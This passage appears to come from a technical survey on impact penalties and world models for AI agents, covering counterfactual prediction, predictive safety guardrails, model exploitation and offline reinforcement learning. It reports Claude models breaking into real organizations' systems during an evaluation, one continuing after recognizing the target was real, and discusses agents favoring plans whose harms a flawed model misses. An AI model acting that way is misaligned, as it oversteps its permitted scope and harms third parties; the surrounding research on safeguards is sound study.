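The calculations above compare averages. An interventional prediction, written P(s′ | s, do(a)), gives the probabilities of different outcomes if the agent takes action a in state s. An individual counterfactual instead holds fixed the hidden chance factors of one case.

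*Counterfactual World Models* explains the difference with a boat pushed by an unseen current. Before departure, the best prediction for each heading averages over the possible currents. After the boat arrives, its position reveals something about the actual current. We can then ask where the boat would have ended up on another heading in that same current.

The paper proves that ordinary data isn't enough to answer this question without further assumptions. Each record shows what happened under one action, but not what would have happened under another with the same chance factors. Let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose action a produces the outcome U. Action a′ produces U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. In both worlds, each action's outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, so even unlimited data would look the same. Yet if a produced 0.9, a′ would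 have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

Two natural ways of writing an impact penalty disagree here:

- Averaging before comparing gives |E[Y(a′)] − E[Y(a)]|, where Y is the outcome. This is 0 in both worlds.
- Comparing before averaging gives E|Y(a′) − Y(a)|. This is 0 in the first world and E|1 − 2U| = 1/2 in the second.

Ordinary data can therefore determine the first penalty but not the second. The first is never larger than the second, so it can miss changes to individual cases but can't exaggerate them.

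A more powerful generative model doesn't solve the problem. Such a model turns a random number u into an outcome, but inferring the u behind an observed outcome and reusing it with another action doesn't establish what that action would have caused. Replacing u with 1 − u for just one of the actions would fit the data equally well and give different counterfactual answers. The paper treats its result as an instance of a known limit in causal inference, and cites work from 1997 on evaluating social programs.

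The distinction can matter for impact penalties, although the paper is not about them. Suppose the maintenance agent considers switching to another backup program, and each program fails on 10% of nights. Switching does not change the average number of failures, but it may change which nights have them. If both programs would fail on the same nights, switching changes nothing. If they would never fail on the same night, switching changes the outcome on 20% of nights, and if their failures are independent, on 18%. The logs are consistent with all three possibilities because only one program can run each night.

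The average is enough if the designers care only about the number of lost backups. But it hides harm to particular customers if one customer's files are safe on nights when another's are lost.

Comparing individual cases can also count too many changes as impact. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, even a small movement can eventually change the weather. A penalty on such changes would push the agent toward doing nothing, and lowering λ enough to let it act might let it cause real harm. They expect this problem to be worse for agents that predict consequences in detail. Averaging over possible outcomes before comparing them would plausibly help, since a movement that changes the date of a storm need not change the chance of one. But it wouldn't help an agent that could predict the weather exactly, because that agent would have no uncertainty to average over.

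### Which penalties ordinary data can support

Attainable utility preservation averages over possible outcomes before comparing actions, because each Qᵢ is an expected value. Relative reachability compares the actual state with the state that inaction would have produced. This difference doesn't matter in a deterministic world, where each action leads to only one state. When outcomes are random, relative reachability requires an individual counterfactual.

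| Penalty | Can ordinary data determine it? |
| --- | --- |
| Attainable utility, computed before acting | Yes, under the two conditions below |
| Relative reachability in a world without chance | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Relative reachability from the starting state | Yes, under the same conditions, since the baseline is already known |
| Relative reachability from inaction in a world with chance, comparing matched cases | No, it needs an assumption about how chance affects both actions |
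| Number of individual cases changed in a world with chance | No, for the same reason |

Designers sometimes make the extra assumption without discussing it. In the 2020 future-task method, the agent gets an auxiliary reward when both it and an imaginary reference agent can complete some later task. The formula treats the two agents' successes as independent. If each would succeed 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time, so an agent that has changed nothing still loses some reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to interfere only in deterministic environments.

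A model can estimate even the average effect of an action only if the data include that action in similar situations and whoever chose the actions didn't use relevant information that the model lacks. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. Similarly, if server administrators deleted a directory only after a phone call confirmed that nobody used it, the logs would show that deletion is almost always harmless. An agent that makes no phone calls could then wrongly conclude that its own deletions would be just as safe. Designers can check the logs for missing actions but can't use them to rule out hidden information.

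The shortage of examples that affects density models also affects the first condition, because the logs contain almost no deletions of shared directories. A world model can partly make up for this by using information about how the server works, such as a list of which programs use which files.

### When physics fills the gap

For some physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* offers an approximate way around its own impossibility result. Let y be the observed outcome of action a, and let μ(s, a) be the model's average prediction. The paper estimates the outcome of another action a′ as

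ŷ(a′) = y + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a).

The estimate combines the observed outcome, which includes the effect of the hidden disturbance, with the model's prediction of how changing the action would change that outcome. It is exact if the effects of the disturbance and the action add. Changing the action then makes the same difference whatever the disturbance, so the two ways of writing an impact penalty give the same result.

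Effects nearly add when the action and the disturbance are separate, smooth forces acting for a short time h. A boat's engine and a steady current are an example. The engine can alter the effect of the current only by first moving the boat to a place where the current is different. The outcome can then be written as

y = s + h·v(s, a) + h·w(s, ε) + remainder,

where ε is the hidden disturbance and the remainder is at most C·h² in size, averaged over disturbances. The typical error of the estimate is at most 2C·h². When the disturbance has a clear enough effect on the outcome, the share of its variance left unexplained shrinks in proportion to h² for short durations. Given the same information, no other method can achieve a generally faster rate.

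The paper tested this on simulated robots and vehicles, using models trained only on ordinary data. For a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a liquid-pouring task, the estimates explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. Without the observed outcome, the same models explained 38–46%. Even a predictor with the exact simulator, but no access to the disturbance, explained only about half. For an underwater vehicle, the model needed sixteen times as much training data to reach 90–94%.

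The method failed where the effects were not additive. A worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command affects large commands more than small ones. When this fault was simulated on the robot hand, the estimates were worse than guessing the average. They also failed when a robot might or might not touch a block, even when the average predictions were exact. Other failures came from the choice of measurement, such as raw pixels, which change abruptly at the edges of objects.

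Ordinary data can't confirm that a system meets the condition. If outcomes vary much more under one action than another, that is a sign that the action and the disturbance interact. But equal variation doesn't rule out an interaction. In the example with U and 1 − U, outcomes vary equally under both actions, and the formula still gives the wrong answer.

File deletion doesn't fit the smooth-physics condition, since a program that needs a missing file stops abruptly. But administrators can often copy a server, which they can't do with a boat. They could run the old backup program on one copy and the new one on another, with the same incoming requests and random numbers, and compare the results case by case. This would supply the paired results that ordinary logs lack, but only for the systems they copied and only while the copies were running.

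## How well learned models predict the consequences of agents' actions

When administrators can't copy a server, an impact penalty has to rely on a learned world model. *Computer-Using World Model* points out that although desktop software is digital and deterministic, users can't try one action, see the result and then try another from the same starting point.

### Predicting the next state of a text world

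Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to act as world models for five text environments. Given the history and the agent's next action, the model writes the environment's reply. ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments) and TextWorld (a generated adventure) are games with fixed rules. WebShop simulates an online store, and StableToolBench imitates software tools. The training data came from GPT-4o agents and included 40,000 recorded runs for each game, 70,000 for the store and 160,000 single exchanges with tools.

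The table shows how often the prediction matched the real reply exactly. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given three examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues trained on the data.

| Environment | Claude with three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
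| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | not measured |

Exact matching is strict when several wordings would be correct, as in TextWorld. Even so, a small model with data from the environment clearly beat a stronger model without that data. Accuracy in the games leveled off after about 20,000 runs, but in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 exchanges. A company server, with its many programs and commands, is probably more like StableToolBench than the games.

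The two best results also relied on information that a real agent may lack. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. The equivalent for the maintenance agent would be a complete list of which programs use which directories.

Small errors can also add up over a long simulation. If a model is right 98.6% of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step rollout contains at least one error about half the time. To see whether such errors matter, Li and colleagues let agents carry out tasks inside the world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio in the table is

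CR = (success rate on replay) / (success rate when working directly in the real environment),

averaged over seven agents. It stayed above 0.9 in the games, so most errors did not ruin the plan. It was lower in WebShop, mainly because the model had to invent search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

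The ratio depends only on whether the agent completes its task. A simulation that correctly predicted a clean kitchen but missed a broken vase would count as consistent, even though an impact penalty relies on predictions of such side effects.

### Agents that behave unlike the training data

The ALFWorld model predicted well for room layouts and room types that were absent from its training data, but less well for unfamiliar agents. Weak agents often take actions that have little to do with the task, and the GPT-4o runs contained few such actions.

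To test whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The next table shows results for agents that appeared in neither dataset. Each pair of percentages gives the agent's success rate inside the world model, then its success rate when the same actions were replayed in the actual environment.

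| Unfamiliar agent | Ratio, GPT-4o data | Ratio, varied data | Inside model and on replay, GPT-4o data | Inside model and on replay, varied data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 | 5.6%, 6.2% | 13.4%, 10.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 | 32.3%, 39.0% | 51.3%, 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 28.7%, 36.4% | 52.3%, 36.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.92 | 0.82 | 36.9%, 51.8% | 56.9%, 45.6% |

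The rise in GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 amounts to only about eight more successes in roughly 200 tasks. Average success on replay across the four agents barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the varied data included its runs.

The direction of the errors may matter more for conservatism than the ratio. The model trained on GPT-4o data underestimated how often the plans of all four unfamiliar agents would work, while the model trained on varied data overestimated it for all four, by about 10 percentage points on average. The test covered predictions of success, not harm, but it shows that broader training data can turn underestimates into overestimates.

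### Predicting risks for computer agents

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to check the actions of a GPT-4o agent that operates a desktop computer. Before each action, the world model predicts how the screen will change and how the action is likely to affect the task in the longer term, then compares both predictions with a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent must revise its action and its plan. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles option D (deleting old logs), a clean-up looks harmless at the time but makes a later audit impossible.

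The table gives results on OS-Harm, a benchmark from which Chen and colleagues used 100 desktop tasks. Each percentage point is therefore one task.

| Predicting model | Tasks that complied with the safety rules | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 22% |
| SafePred-8B, a small fine-tuned model | 94% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max, a large proprietary model | 99% | 35% |

With the four other predicting models, compliance ranged from 92% to 98% and completion from 19% to 38%. Larger models generally did better. The smaller open models without fine-tuning often misclassified reasonable exploration as a serious risk, which made the agent too cautious. SafePred-8B learned from 1,575 examples of larger models' predictions on OS-Harm itself, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

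These results reflect both the quality of the predictions and the effect of the advice and replanning that follow them. Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which several systems labeled each step of recorded web tasks as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% and 89.4% for the two best systems that judged actions without predicting their consequences. One of those two raised fewer false alarms than SafePred. However, the risks in those tasks were all immediate, so prediction had little chance to help.

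Delayed risks are a better test. OS-Harm had 44 tasks with such risks, including some where an agent might store a password in plain text. SafePred raised compliance on these tasks from 93.2% to 100%, and removing its long-term predictions lowered compliance to 93.1%. This suggests the predictions mattered, but the difference is only three tasks, and a language model judged compliance. Adding general safety instructions to the prompt also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% without them. The paper lists 35% completion for SafePred, but this appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks, and the paper's other results imply about 25%.

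*SeerGuard* describes a similar check for phone agents. With one small model, the check raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596, but that score doesn't measure how much of the gain came from correct predictions.

### From a prediction to a safer action

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separately examines whether agents use predictions, whether the predictions are right, and whether the predictions' content changes what agents do.

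They first compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The agents worked on digital office tasks with rules about access to tools and data, and on simulated household chores. The office figures below are safety scores out of 100. The household figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

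| Agent | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: required | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

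Required checks improved safety for all four agents in the office tasks but only for Gemini in the household tasks. They also made the agents process about 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. GLM's completion score on the office tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

When predictions were optional, agents requested at least one in only 25–47% of office tasks and 0–16% of household tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks, yet its safe-success rate there was 5.5 points lower than when predictions weren't available. Predictions couldn't have caused that drop, so household differences of this size may be due to chance or to merely offering the tool.

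Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven models could predict, on recorded runs, whether the current action and later ones would break a safety rule. The models often had fairly high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky actions. Several missed considerably more of them after the first step, though not every model declined steadily. Giving the models the full safety rules for a task sometimes helped them catch more risks.

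A model can have high accuracy and still miss most risky actions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a model flags ten of those and nothing else. It classifies 96% of the actions correctly but catches only 20% of the risky ones.

To predict a later step in these tests, a model must also predict which action the agent will choose next, so some of the errors may be about the agent rather than the environment. A rollout of inaction doesn't require that prediction because it specifies that the agent does nothing.

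Finally, Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did with predictions. In the office tasks, agents changed their next action 88–95% of the time after asking for a prediction, but they corrected unsafe actions only 0–20% of the time. The researchers then altered the feedback that Qwen3.5-27B received from the required checks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task-completion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
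| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action on a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

An irrelevant explanation did not lower the safety score, so the agent apparently didn't need a relevant one to behave more safely. But the check still used the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so this result does not show that the prediction was useless. Reversing the verdict gave the highest safety score, probably because most actions are safe and the check then blocked them, leaving the agent few chances to break rules.

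Running each action on a copy of the environment and observing the outcome did no better than using the learned predictions. Each run covered only one action, and the agent could break a rule later. Testing each command on a copy of the server would therefore not be enough unless the test also covered what the agent did next.

Other evidence suggests that agents do respond to the content of predictions. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent predictions from a separately trained model and varied how far ahead that model predicted.

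| Prediction | Science tasks completed | Web tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The rest of the task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Predicting several steps ahead helped more than predicting only the next observation. On the web tasks, however, predicting all the way to the end gave slightly worse results than not predicting. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a long prediction and can disrupt an agent that was doing well.

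The agent changed its action after 16–25% of the predictions. In a sample the researchers examined, 76.8% of the predictions that changed an action were warnings of failure or lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of those that changed nothing. When the agent received only the warnings, it completed 65.2% of the science tasks and kept most of the gain there, but it lost almost all of the small gain in the web tasks.

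These warnings were about failing the assigned task, which the agent already had a reason to avoid. A warning that a command will break somebody else's program may have less effect. An impact penalty doesn't depend on the agent heeding a warning, because the prediction directly affects its score. But an agent that maximizes this score can exploit errors in the prediction.

### Plans that exploit a model's mistakes

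Model exploitation happens when an agent uses a learned model to choose plans and favors those whose harms or other drawbacks the model fails to predict. A plan's estimated value is its true value, including any penalty, plus the model's error, and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. Even if the errors average zero over all plans, the chosen plan is more likely than others to have a large positive error.

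Suppose a server has 300 shared directories of 200 gigabytes each, and programs are using all of them. For each directory, the world model has a 99% chance of predicting that deletion will break a service and a 1% chance of predicting no harm. An agent that deleted a directory at random would have a 1% chance of picking one that the model wrongly predicts is safe to delete. A maximizing agent looks for those directories, because deleting one seems to free 200 gigabytes without causing harm. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one such directory exists, and the agent deletes it.

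In their 2018 paper on world models, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using only a learned simulation of the game. In some simulated runs, the agent found ways of moving that prevented the monsters from firing. With the simulation's randomness set very low, the agent survived for an average of about 2,090 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random. Adding randomness to the simulation made its flaws harder to exploit, and the best agent trained that way survived for about 1,090 steps in the real game.

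Evidence from recent language-model agents is less direct. Li and colleagues tested whether a world model could prevent irreversible mistakes in WebShop, where buying a product ends the task. Before buying, the agent simulated the purchase. It went ahead only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows success rates for four of the seven agents, by the maximum number of purchases the agent could simulate.

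| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents did better with checks than without, but four of them gained less with up to 50 checks than at their peak. Li and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, in which repeated checks change the agent's context and behavior and so make the world model's predictions less reliable.

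Selection could produce the same pattern. If the model wrongly approves 5% of bad purchases and the agent keeps proposing bad ones, the chance that the model approves at least one is about 10% after two checks, 40% after ten and 92% after 50. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the decline may also be due to chance, since with about 200 tasks per agent, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

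An agent can also predict zero impact because it is mistaken about where it is acting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models, told they were in a simulation without internet access, broke into three organizations' real systems and for part of the time believed those systems were simulated. An impact penalty based on that belief would have been close to zero, although the belief doesn't explain why one model, Opus 4.7, continued after recognizing that its target was real.

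With the numbers from the original example, the maintenance agent deletes the shared directory once it puts the chance of breaking a real service below 16%. It would therefore delete the directory if it were more than 84% sure that its server was simulated, provided that its reward also counts space freed in a simulation.

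## Which estimate holds up better in unfamiliar situations

Even when an agent knows exactly where it is acting, its models may have been trained in a different setting. How much harm this does depends on what has changed since training, and on whether the agent relies on a density estimate of what people do or a world model that predicts the effects of its own actions.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

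P(s) is how often each situation s occurs, and P(s′ | s, a) describes the laws that determine what action a does in that situation.

- The situation can be new while the laws stay the same, so that only P(s) changes. The maintenance agent might meet a server with an unfamiliar set of programs on an operating system it knows.
- The laws can change, which alters P(s′ | s, a). After a software update, deleting a directory might also delete every backup of it.
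- A familiar action can have a new effect, as in option D, where deleting old logs breaks a billing program that has yet to read them.

Familiar actions can gain new effects in either of the other two ways. The unread logs are an unusual feature of one server, but an update that made the billing program read its logs later would cause the same failure everywhere. This case needs separate treatment because the new effects can't be predicted from ordinary human behavior.

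### The argument that unfamiliar actions get refused

The case for likelihood limits has three premises.

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a density model gives dangerous actions a low probability.
2. An agent under a likelihood limit refuses to take improbable actions.
3. Refusing is safe, because a person can take over.

An action doesn't necessarily get a low probability just because the situation is unfamiliar, since the estimates β̂(a | s) for all the actions in a situation always add up to one. Suppose a server uses a storage system the model has never encountered, and it can't tell which of 500 commands an administrator would choose. If it spreads its probability evenly, each command gets 0.2%, and a threshold of 0.1% allows all 500, including any that erase the disk. If it spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 commands, each gets 0.02%, and the threshold blocks them all, regardless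 of which are harmful.

An AI refuses an action for being improbable only if its design includes a probability threshold. A quantilizer always picks some action, and a KL penalty discourages improbable actions without forbidding them.

Designers could also stop the agent in situations that the model rates as improbable, but this check can fail, since the image models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

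The correct probability may also be unclear. If no administrator has used the new storage system, there is no record of what administrators do with it. Some would read the manual, some would guess, and many would call the vendor. Server logs contain commands but not phone calls, so a model trained on them could miss that people facing an unfamiliar system most often stop and ask for help.

Even an exact record might not help much if people make more mistakes in new situations. Suppose administrators break a service in 1% of familiar jobs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. Under Taylor's bound, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 breaks a service at most ten times as often as they do. The limit is therefore 10% for familiar jobs, but it is 200% for unfamiliar ones and so rules nothing out.

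Refusing is usually the less serious mistake, but a shift can cause many refusals at once. If an update makes the commands on a thousand servers look unusual, the agent may refuse a thousand jobs on the same day. The administrators then have a reason to lower the threshold at the same time as the servers have become unfamiliar to the agent.

None of these premises covers option D, which a likelihood limit allows even with a perfect density model.

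### The argument that causes stay the same

The case for impact penalties relies on prediction instead of habit.

1. When situations change, the mechanisms that connect actions to their effects usually stay the same.
2. A world model learns those mechanisms, so its predictions remain accurate in new situations.
3. An accurate prediction of harm leads to a penalty, so the agent avoids the harm.

When only the situation is new, the mechanisms stay the same by definition. When the mechanisms themselves change, some usually stay the same, because a software update rarely changes everything. A program that needs a missing file will still fail, even if the update has changed how backups work. A record of habits can't be separated into parts that still apply and parts that don't. It shows that administrators often ran a command, but not which facts about the old system made the command safe.

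A correct mechanism is still not enough if the model lacks a relevant fact. To predict the harm from option D, the model needs some information about the unread logs, though it doesn't need to be certain. In the original example, D scores 8 − 1,000r, where r is the model's probability that deleting the logs breaks billing. Deleting temporary files scores 5, so the agent prefers that to D whenever r is above 0.3%. But a model with no information about the billing program might put r below that.

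The most doubtful premise is that world models learn mechanisms, because correlations can also predict well. Suppose that on the training servers, 99% of the directories nobody had modified for a year were unused. A model could predict almost perfectly by treating every such directory as safe to delete. On a server full of reference data, which programs read daily and nobody modifies, the same rule would miss nearly every harmful deletion. A model that tracked which programs open which files would be right on both kinds of server, but only slightly more accurate on the training servers.

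### Routes without a map

An experiment with taxi routes provides evidence about both arguments. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Like a density model, these transformers model behavior, but one that had also learned the street map should be able to continue a route from any intersection.

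On the usual tests, nearly 100% of the models' top predictions were legal turns, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones, chosen at random. The table shows how often the model still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
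| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in roughly a third of trips. That is close to the share of trips that failed, which suggests that almost any detour made a trip fail.

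Another test resembles a likelihood limit, because Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. They compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should have allowed the same continuations after both. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the models trained on shortest routes scored 10% and 5%, and the random-walk model scored 50%. A threshold rule built on such a model could allow an action after one route and forbid it after another, even when the route makes no difference to what the action does.

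The map implied by the random-walk model was also inaccurate. When the researchers reconstructed the streets from the model's routes, some ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so random errors alone don't explain the result.

Still, models learned far more from random walks than from good driving. Random walks include many turns that no sensible driver would take, so they show what happens away from the usual path. The random-walk dataset was also the largest, with 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million in the shortest-route dataset. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since a model of the same size trained on 31 million routes in varied traffic failed about as badly as the one trained on shortest routes. The same pattern appeared in the board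 game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games handled forced moves but one trained on championship games did not.

Administrators' logs mostly record competent people doing routine work, so they resemble shortest routes more than random walks. They are a natural source for a base policy but a poor one for learning what unusual actions do.

### Orbits without gravity

Planets provide a cleaner test because the true mechanism is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means a perfect fit). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law,

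F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that fit these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law. The orbit model had evidently learned ways to predict orbits that did not work for the closely related task of predicting forces.

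An impact penalty depends on this kind of carry-over if designers train a world model on ordinary server activity and then use it to predict the harm from deletions nobody has made. In the paper's Othello experiments, models also tended not to distinguish between different boards with the same legal next moves. A server model could similarly fail to distinguish between two servers that behave alike from day to day, even though only one runs a monthly billing job.

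In a reply titled *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show that the failure is not inevitable. They point out that the orbit model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together and did so only roughly. They trained other transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make long forecasts more stable. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

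| Past positions available | How well activations encode force (R²) | How well they encode the shape of the orbit (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A model given two of the planet's positions represented the force acting on it, as Newton did, while a model given 100 fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitting model made more accurate forecasts, so designers who chose by forecasting accuracy would have rejected the model that represented the force.

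Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of forces would generalize better to radically new situations, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from the models' internal activations and doesn't show that the force-based model would pass the earlier test, which required applying what a model had learned to a new task.

Designers can also build the mechanism into the model. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that forecast a pendulum's motion from a pair of images. One predicted visual features step by step. The other estimated the pendulum's position and speed once, then calculated later values using equations of motion with learned energy and friction terms. The researchers then changed the pendulum but gave neither model any information about the change. The table gives the error in predicted acceleration for a pendulum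 with friction, in radians per second squared.

| Pendulum | No built-in mechanics | Built-in mechanics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 10.12 | 0.41 |
| Longer rod | 9.91 | 2.74 |
| Doubled mass | 10.48 | 1.65 |

Changes to the rod's length or the mass amount to changes in the physical laws for a model that can't observe them. They made the errors of the model with built-in mechanics four to seven times as large, though still well below those of the other model. In a separate test, letting the model re-estimate how gravity and rod length affect the swing from 32 observed frames helped only a little, reducing the angle error from 0.75 to 0.62 radians.

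Christou and colleagues also trained several models of planetary motion, and the one that forecast best in ordinary conditions was not the best on highly elongated orbits. Accuracy in familiar situations therefore did not reliably predict which model would do well in unfamiliar ones.

For a server, the closest equivalent to a built-in equation of motion is probably a complete record of which programs depend on which files. The model could use this record instead of inferring dependencies from patterns in the logs.

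### A comparison from offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two estimates. An agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded actions and results, and researchers then measure how well it performs.

Some methods keep the agent near the recorded behavior. BRAC penalizes divergence from an estimate of the policy that produced the data, much as a KL penalty does. BEAR is meant to confine the agent to actions the data support. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance between the agent's action and the recorded one.

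Other methods learn a world model and let the agent practice inside it. In MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, the agent receives the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward and u measures the world model's uncertainty. In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any of several separately trained models gives for its prediction. The penalty is meant to prevent model exploitation, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for this whole approach. MOReL uses a hard cutoff on uncertainty instead, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

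Yu and colleagues compared methods on three simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows scores averaged over the robots. "Random" data come from an untrained agent and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Mixed" data contain everything an agent did while learning. Most of the "medium-expert" data combine data from a partly trained agent and a fully trained one.

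| Recorded behavior | Plain imitation | BEAR | BRAC-v | World model without penalty | MOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4.5 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO did best on the random and mixed data, and staying near the recorded behavior did best on the medium data. Yu and colleagues suggest that the medium data contained too little variety for the world model to generalize, an explanation consistent with the taxi experiment. These results are averages, and scores differed widely between robots. On the medium-expert data, plain imitation led on average only because of one robot, for which it scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO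 often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it.

Two other tasks required behavior that was not in the data. The recordings showed a two-legged robot running and a four-legged robot walking straight ahead. The researchers then rewarded the two-legged robot for jumping and the four-legged one for moving at a 30-degree angle.

| New task | Best recorded run | BEAR | BRAC-p | BRAC-v | MOPO |
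| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumping | 1,809 | 17 | 1,070 | 871 | 4,017 |
| Moving at an angle | 2,312 | 1,658 | 1,807 | 2,333 | 2,531 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that methods without a world model cannot outperform the best recorded run. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since BRAC-v narrowly did so on the second task. The result for jumping is much clearer, since the world model remained useful in a new situation with the same physics, well beyond the behavior it had learned from.

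However, BRAC's low score for jumping is not necessarily a failure of conservatism, because a likelihood limit is supposed to keep an agent from doing things the trusted policy never did. The benchmark scores agents on reward, including reward from new behavior, and does not measure harmful side effects.

### Later comparisons and what the scores measure

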